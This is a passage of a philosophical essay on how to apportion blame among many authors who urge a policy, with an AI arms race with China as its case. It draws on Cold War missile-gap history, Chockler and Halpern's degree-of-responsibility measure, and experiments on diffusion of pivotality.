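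The American build-up would almost certainly have happened without the Gaither report. The United States was already testing an intercontinental missile in June 1957, five months before the panel reported, although that test failed. Eisenhower rejected most of the panel's advice. The air force and the CIA made their own alarming forecasts, and by 1958 these included several hundred Soviet missiles, perhaps as early as 1959. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. American intelligence had already made a similar mistake in the mid-1950s, when it overestimated the number of Soviet long-range bombers.

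This is closer to overdetermination than the Einstein letter is, because there were several sources of alarm and the build-up would probably have gone ahead even if any one of them had been absent. The Gaither report may still have affected the scale of the programme or the tone of the 1960 campaign, since politicians could cite the leaked conclusions of eminent experts, but nobody has isolated that effect.

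People who cite the missile gap as a lesson for AI suggest that the alarm as a whole brought forward the mass deployment of intercontinental missiles by about five years, since the Soviets began their own large build-up only later. That estimate is uncertain too, because the United States didn't slow its programme once satellites had disproved the gap. Either fear had never been the only reason for the programme, or a programme of that size is hard to stop when its reason disappears. Work had also continued at Los Alamos, the Manhattan Project's weapons laboratory, after it became clear that there was no German bomb to deter. The physicist Joseph Rotblat resigned when he learned this in late 1944, and he was the only scientist to leave for that reason.

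Later critics fault the people who promoted the missile gap mainly for being wrong about the Soviet Union. Ellsberg, one of the harshest, thought that he and his colleagues had unintentionally but inexcusably made the world less safe by spending years on an imaginary threat and ignoring the real dangers of the arms race. The air force, the CIA and a presidential candidate were also claiming that there was a missile gap, but he evidently didn't think this cleared him.

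### How far the comparison goes

In both cases the lasting complaint was about the evidence for a race, and the fact that many others gave the same warning did little to answer it. Critics make the same complaint about Aschenbrenner's warning on China. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists concludes that Americans should find out what a rival is really doing before they start a "sprint" to build a new weapon, though it accepts that some sprints are justified. Americans can also underestimate a rival, as when officials expected the Soviets to need a decade to build an atomic bomb and they took four years.

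Two cases can't show how often a warning makes a difference, and these two are unusual because they are famous. The archives must hold many warnings that nobody acted on, so a fairer sample would probably include more texts that changed nothing. It would also include warnings about rivals who really were racing. People use these two as cautionary tales because the rival wasn't racing, so they are poor evidence of how often such warnings are mistaken.

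The Einstein letter is also an imperfect model for Aschenbrenner's essay because it was private. Szilárd and Einstein needed to convince only President Roosevelt, who had the power to act, and their letter gave Berlin nothing to react to. Aschenbrenner had no such access to a president, but he published his essay, so it could reach investors, journalists and congressional staff, as well as officials in Beijing. The Gaither report falls between the two, since it was secret until the press reported its warnings, which the Soviets could then read too.

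## How much blame falls on one author among many

Einstein got much of the public blame for the atomic bomb, although Szilárd had more to do with it. Many people would also share any blame for an AI race. Andreessen warned of Chinese dominance before Aschenbrenner did, Schmidt's commission told Congress to spend more, and Biden's officials restricted chips. The number of people involved makes Aschenbrenner's part small only if the blame for a harm is a fixed amount divided among the contributors.

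### Dividing a harm among its contributors

The simplest way to divide a harm is to give everyone an equal share. In the earlier example, a policy did 1,000 units of harm and 120 influential texts called for it, so each author's share is about 8.3 units. If another 120 authors had joined in, each share would have fallen to about 4.2, although none of the first 120 would have behaved better. The philosopher Alex Kaiserman calls this way of thinking the "pie fallacy". It also gives wrongdoers a reason to recruit accomplices, because each additional person reduces everyone else's share.

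Compensation is different, because the victim's loss is a fixed sum. *Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) discusses two children, Suzy and Billy, whose rocks hit a $100 bottle at the same moment. The owner can't collect more than $100, however many children threw rocks. But in much of American law, if Billy has no money, the owner can recover the full $100 from Suzy. So courts can treat the loss as fixed without excusing one wrongdoer because there was another.

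Parfit gave the best-known argument against counting shares, in the same chapter of *Reasons and Persons* as his discussion of sets of acts. Rising water has trapped a hundred miners, and four people standing on a platform can raise the lift that will save them. You could be the fourth, or you could go elsewhere and save ten other people by yourself, in which case a fifth person will take your place on the platform. If you count your share of the lives saved, you should stay, because a quarter of a hundred is 25, which is more than ten. But the miners will be saved either way, so if you stay, the only difference is that the ten die.

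Shares can also mislead in the opposite direction. Suppose that nobody can replace you on the platform, and that you could save fifty people elsewhere. Your share of the miners is still 25, so leaving seems better. But if you leave, a hundred miners die so that you can save fifty other people.

Dividing blame equally among authors overstates what one author adds if someone else was about to publish the same text, and understates it if every text was needed. Suppose a policy that does 1,000 units of harm needs ten texts, and exactly ten appear. Each author's share is 100 units, but any one of them could have prevented all 1,000 by not publishing.

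Parfit was asking what people should do, and his argument doesn't show that shares are useless after they have acted. Nobody would object if the four rescuers split a reward equally. Petersson also divides the harm after the fact when he calculates that each Dresden crewman's share came to more than four deaths. His figure is a good answer to a crewman who thinks his part was trivial, but it can't measure how badly the man behaved. If twice as many men had flown and killed the same number of people, each share would have halved, but no crewman would have been less guilty for that reason.

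### One bullet or two

If blame isn't a fixed sum, we need some other way to decide how much of it each contributor deserves. The philosopher Sara Bernstein, in *Causal Proportions and Moral Responsibility*, shows how hard this is by comparing two killings. In each, two assassins who don't know about each other shoot one man. The first victim is an ordinary man, and either bullet would have killed him. The second is unusually hardy, and it takes both bullets to kill him. None of the assassins knows how tough the target is. Are the first two assassins more responsible for their victim's death than the second two are for theirs?

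There are three possible answers, and each has something to be said for it.

- They bear the same responsibility. All four assassins did the same thing with the same intention, and the victim's toughness was out of their control.
- The ordinary man's assassins bear more. Each of them did enough to kill him, while each of the others did only half of what was needed.
- The ordinary man's assassins bear less. He would have died whatever either of them did, while the hardy man would have lived if either assassin had held fire.

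Judging the assassins equally responsible fits the view that Nora and Iris, who published the same essay in different countries, are equally blameworthy. Bernstein rejects that judgment about the assassins because she thinks people are responsible for an outcome in proportion to how much they caused it. She accepts that this makes responsibility partly a matter of luck, which she calls "proportionality luck", since the hardy man's constitution changes how much each assassin contributed to his death.

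Bernstein doesn't choose between the other two answers. To show the appeal of the last one, she imagines five soldiers who must all press their buttons to launch a weapon at children. Four press theirs, but the fifth refuses, which saves the children. A contribution seems to matter a great deal when the outcome depends on it. But when we think of causes as producing their effects, the way a push moves a cart, a bullet that kills a man unaided seems to contribute more than a bullet that needs help. Bernstein concludes that we have two ideas of causation and no clear rule about which one to use when we assign responsibility. She also mentions a hundred assassins who each press a button that would be enough to kill the victim. Many people feel that having so many assassins lessens each one's responsibility.

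An author has the same kind of luck, because nobody can know in advance how much persuasion a government needs. If Washington was hard to persuade, every prominent call for a race may have been necessary, but if it was easy to persuade, there were more than enough. In that second case, Aschenbrenner is better off than any of the assassins. Each assassin's shot was either enough to kill or needed for the death, while one essay among a surplus was neither enough to persuade Washington nor needed to.

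### Enough, or needed

Simpler cases help to decide which of these two features matters more for responsibility. Suppose it takes twenty barrels of poison to kill the fish in a river, and one factory dumps fifteen while another dumps five. Each factory's poison was needed, so if we measure contributions by how necessary they were, the two factories contributed equally. That seems wrong, because the factory that dumped fifteen barrels did much more to kill the fish.

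Suppose two factories each tip twenty barrels of poison into a river, and we learn that a third did the same. Each factory's poison is then further from being necessary for the harm, since two others would have to hold back before it mattered. But it is hard to believe that the discovery makes the first two less to blame. If we instead measure a contribution by how close it comes to being enough to cause the harm, nothing changes, because twenty barrels are enough whoever else is polluting the river.

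These cases favour sufficiency, and on that measure the ordinary man's assassins contributed more. A defender of sufficiency can still explain why the hardy man's assassins seem so guilty. Either of them could have saved the victim by not shooting, and failing to prevent a death you could have prevented is a separate reason for blame. The moral comparison remains difficult because one reason counts more heavily against the ordinary man's assassins and the other against the hardy man's. Carolina Sartorio, who independently devised a similar puzzle, found both views appealing and admitted that she didn't know which kind of contribution matters for responsibility.

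If this is right, the defence of Aschenbrenner only partly succeeds. Suppose ten texts are enough to bring about a policy. One text supplies a tenth of what the policy needs, whether thirty texts appear or three hundred, so other hawks' texts don't reduce his contribution. Their texts do mean that he couldn't have prevented the policy by staying silent, so nobody can blame him for failing to prevent it, though they can still blame him for helping to bring it about.

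Sufficiency is harder to apply to essays than to barrels, however, because how close one essay came to being enough depends on what else we take for granted. If we take the other 29 texts for granted, the policy was coming anyway, so any essay would count as enough, whatever it said. If we take nothing for granted, one essay by an author in his early twenties is nowhere near enough to move a superpower. The figure of a tenth comes from leaving out the other texts but keeping everything else that made Washington receptive, such as its general hostility to China. There is no obvious rule for what to keep and what to leave out.

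### Whether anyone can be "more of a cause"

All of this assumes that one person can cause an outcome to a greater degree than another. Huzeyfe Demirtas, the legal philosopher Michael Moore and others think so. Their main argument is that many sensible practices seem to depend on causation coming in degrees. We hold a driver who was texting more responsible for a crash than the careful driver he hit. Courts can make one defendant pay more than another. Researchers ask which policies contributed most to deaths from COVID-19.

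Sartorio gives an example in which three people each release ten litres of toxic liquid into a lake. All ten litres of the first person's liquid pollute the water, the second person's evaporates completely, and a single drop of the third person's gets through. The first and third both helped to pollute the lake. Unless causal contribution comes in degrees, it seems we can't blame the first more than the third.

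Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025) reply in *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute* that we can say the first person caused more pollution without saying he was more of a cause of it. They think that whenever a philosopher calls one thing more of a cause than another, some other feature explains why, such as how much harm it did, how probable it made the outcome or how necessary it was. We can then base blame directly on that feature, without using degrees of causation.

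They add that these features often conflict, using their own paper as an example. Suppose one author had the idea but did little work, another spent the most hours on routine tasks, and a third wrote most of the words. We can't say who contributed most until we know whether the question is about ideas, hours or words. The same problem arises with blame. If one company director loses a million dollars through mild carelessness typical of directors, and another loses a hundred thousand through gross negligence, we can't decide whom to blame more by asking which of them was more of a cause of the bankruptcy.

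Baron and colleagues accept that necessity and sufficiency come in degrees, but that doesn't solve Bernstein's puzzle about which of the two to use.

Their argument counts against using a single number to measure how much of the AI race Aschenbrenner caused. He might rank high for putting the idea of a government AGI project before the public, like the co-author who had the idea for a paper. He would probably rank far below Schmidt for effort to persuade Washington, and below any commerce secretary for direct effect on China.

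### Counting the changes that would make an act decisive

Chockler and Halpern offer a measure of just one of these features, how close an act came to being decisive. They count an act as a cause if the outcome would have depended on it in some suitably altered version of the situation. If k is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the act decisive, its degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1). An act that was not a cause scores 0.

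The main example is a committee of eleven voting on a candidate. Each winning vote scores 1/(k+1), where k is the number of other people who would have to switch before that vote became decisive. If the candidate wins 6–5, each of the six votes was already decisive, so k is 0 and each scores 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, k is 5 and each vote scores 1/6. If the vote is 1001–0, each scores 1/501.

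Suppose 30 texts push for a policy and 10 would have been enough. We would have to remove 20 of the others before a given text became decisive, so k is 20 and each text scores 1/21, or about 0.05. If exactly 10 texts push for the policy, each scores 1. The table compares these scores with the but-for test, an equal share, and each text's share of the ten needed.

| Texts published, if 10 are enough | But-for test | Equal share | Chockler and Halpern | Share of what was needed |
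|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1/10 | 1 | 1/10 |
| 11 | 0 | 1/11 | 1/2 | 1/10 |
| 30 | 0 | 1/30 | 1/21 | 1/10 |
| 120 | 0 | 1/120 | 1/111 | 1/10 |

The measure avoids the worst feature of the but-for test, under which an eleventh text takes every author from full responsibility to none. Here, the eleventh text only halves each author's score. The measure also doesn't divide a fixed total of responsibility among the authors, since the ten in the first row have a combined score of 10. But as the number of texts grows, each score gets closer to an equal share. At 120 texts it is below 1 per cent, so an author can still escape nearly all responsibility by being one of many.

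Whether he should get it depends on whether the crowd itself is what lessens responsibility. Chockler and Halpern rely on the intuition that a voter in an 11–0 win is less responsible than one in a 6–5 win. The third polluting factory suggests the opposite. One explanation of the conflict is that an act starts to look normal when many people do it, and we make allowances for people who do what is normal, particularly when holding out would be hard. That is a reason for leniency, but it has little to do with how many changes would make an act decisive. Halpern (2014) acknowledges that causal judgements are sensitive to what is normal when he refines the definition of causation in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*. In Washington in 2024, it was normal to be hawkish about China but not to publish 165 pages on superintelligence.

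Chockler and Halpern distinguish blame from responsibility by taking account of what a person believed. They define a person's degree of blame as the responsibility he should expect to have, given the situations he thinks possible. In a firing squad of ten, only one rifle has a live bullet and nobody knows which. The marksman who fired it has responsibility 1 for the death and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

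Suppose an author gives a 20 per cent chance to there being nine other texts, which would make his own decisive, and an 80 per cent chance to there being 29 others. His degree of blame is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 1/21, or about 0.24. The chance of being decisive contributes 0.2 of this, and being one of many causes adds only about 0.04. So for an author who is unsure how many others will write, the result is close to Kagan's.

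The calculation can also use what a person ought to have believed. A doctor may prescribe a drug without knowing it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. His degree of blame for a death is 0 when judged by his own beliefs, but it is high if the danger is well documented and he should have checked. In the same way, an author can't reduce his blame by assuming that plenty of other people are making his argument.

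### What the measure leaves out

Chockler and Halpern say that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for their measure, which takes no account of a person's intentions or alternatives. They say President Truman was in part responsible for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but that to decide whether he acted wrongly we also need to know what else he could have done and what would have followed. So the measure can't distinguish an author who sincerely feared a Chinese dictatorship from a cynic who wanted a government contract.

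The basic version also ignores the size of a contribution. If a porch collapses after one person dumps 900 pounds of rubbish on it and another dumps 100, both get the same score. Chockler and Halpern suggest weighting each contribution. The score is then the act's own weight divided by the sum of that weight and the smallest total weight we would have to remove to make the act decisive.

Suppose Aschenbrenner's essay carried as much weight with officials as five ordinary texts, 29 ordinary texts appeared alongside it, and a total weight of 10 was enough. We would have to remove 20 ordinary texts to make his essay decisive, so it scores 5/(5 + 20), or 0.2. An ordinary text scores 1/25. When every contribution was needed, there is nothing to remove, so the weights make no difference, and the factories with fifteen barrels and five barrels would both still score 1.

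These calculations also assume that the texts are independent. If Aschenbrenner's essay had prompted 20 of the other 29, it would have been decisive despite the surplus, and a count of the texts doesn't show whether it did.

### What people do when they expect not to matter

Economists have tested how people behave when someone else may cause the harm anyway. In *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (2020), Falk, Neuber and Szech showed 252 people, mostly students, a video of mice being gassed, then gave them a choice between receiving €10 and saving the life of a healthy young mouse. The mice they could save were surplus laboratory animals that would otherwise have died, but participants learned this only afterwards.

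In one version, 124 people each decided alone whether to take money and let one mouse die, and 46.0 per cent took the money. In the other, 128 people decided in groups of eight, without communicating. If even one member of a group took the money, all eight of the group's mice would die. Here 58.6 per cent took the money, and every mouse died.

Participants in the groups also estimated the chance that the other seven would all refuse, the only case where their own refusal could save anything. The lower their estimate, the more likely they were to take the money. Even so, 17.9 per cent of those who were certain that their choice couldn't matter turned the money down.

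The researchers repeated the experiment with a choice between keeping €10 and donating €15 to a charity for children with cancer. Of the people deciding alone, 39.7 per cent kept the money. In groups of eight, where one selfish choice destroyed a joint donation of €120, 58.3 per cent kept it, and no group made its donation. When participants unexpectedly faced the same choice again, selfishness rose by 12.5 percentage points in the groups but barely changed among people deciding alone.

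In another version, the eight members chose in turn and could see whether anyone had already destroyed the donation. Once someone had, about 95 per cent of those who followed took the money. Only two of the thirty groups kept their donation intact.

In the groups that chose at the same time, the excuse that a refusal would achieve nothing was almost entirely accurate. Falk and colleagues calculate that in the charity experiment the chance of all seven others refusing was about 0.2 per cent. Participants greatly overestimated that chance, and so did a separate group who only predicted the results and had nothing to gain. So most of those who took the money weren't talking themselves into feeling powerless. If anything, more participants would have taken it had they known the real chance.

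The pattern doesn't appear in every study. *Voting and (im)moral behavior* describes preregistered studies of whether people act more selfishly when they vote than when they decide alone. Two of those studies found no evidence of this, according to *Moral judgement and decision-making*, an overview of recent experiments. The rules may explain the difference. Under majority voting a generous majority can outvote a selfish minority, whereas in the mouse experiment one selfish person could defeat seven others.

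Bartling and Özdemir (2023) tested the excuse "if I don't do it, someone else will" more directly in *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets*. In their study, people did not use it when a social norm condemned the selfish act, but without such a norm they were more inclined to act selfishly if somebody else could otherwise do so. This is worrying for essays about an AI race because there is no settled norm against urging one's government to win, so their writers are in the kind of situation where the excuse seems to have the most influence.

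### How people blame others, and what that proves

Observers also care about who was decisive. In *Pivotality and Responsibility Attribution in Sequential Voting* (2015), Bartling, Fischbacher and Schudy had people vote one after another on how to divide money between themselves and recipients who had no vote. The recipients could then punish individual voters. When the outcome was unpopular, they punished the decisive voter significantly more than the others. Some voters seem to have anticipated this and voted so that somebody else would cast the decisive vote.

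Observers also take group size into account when a group causes harm. The experiments in *Diffusion of punishment in collective norm violations* indicate that people spread punishment across the members of such a group, but not across a group that does something harmless that they consider impure. So ordinary judgements partly reflect both the but-for test and the equal share.

None of this shows that those judgements are correct. Suppose three people vote in turn and all choose the selfish division. The second vote settles the matter, but the second voter differs from the others only in when his turn came. The recipients' standard is a poor guide to who deserves blame, because people could escape blame by arranging not to be the one who settles the matter, as some of the voters apparently tried to do.

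The groups' behaviour is even weaker evidence about what is permissible, because the participants who used the excuse were the ones who got €10. Falk and colleagues quote Andrew Fastow, the finance chief who went to prison for his part in the collapse of the energy company Enron. He said that if he had refused to go along, "they would have just found another CFO, but that doesn't excuse it."

The experiments matter to the philosophical argument in one way, because the case for letting a crowd reduce blame rests largely on intuitions, such as the feeling that each of a hundred assassins is less guilty than each of two. If people feel this partly because a crowd makes conduct look normal, or because they have often needed the excuse themselves, the feeling is weaker evidence than it seems. The intuition that a crowd doesn't reduce blame needs the same scrutiny, since people tend to notice the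 most visible contributor, as the press did with Einstein.
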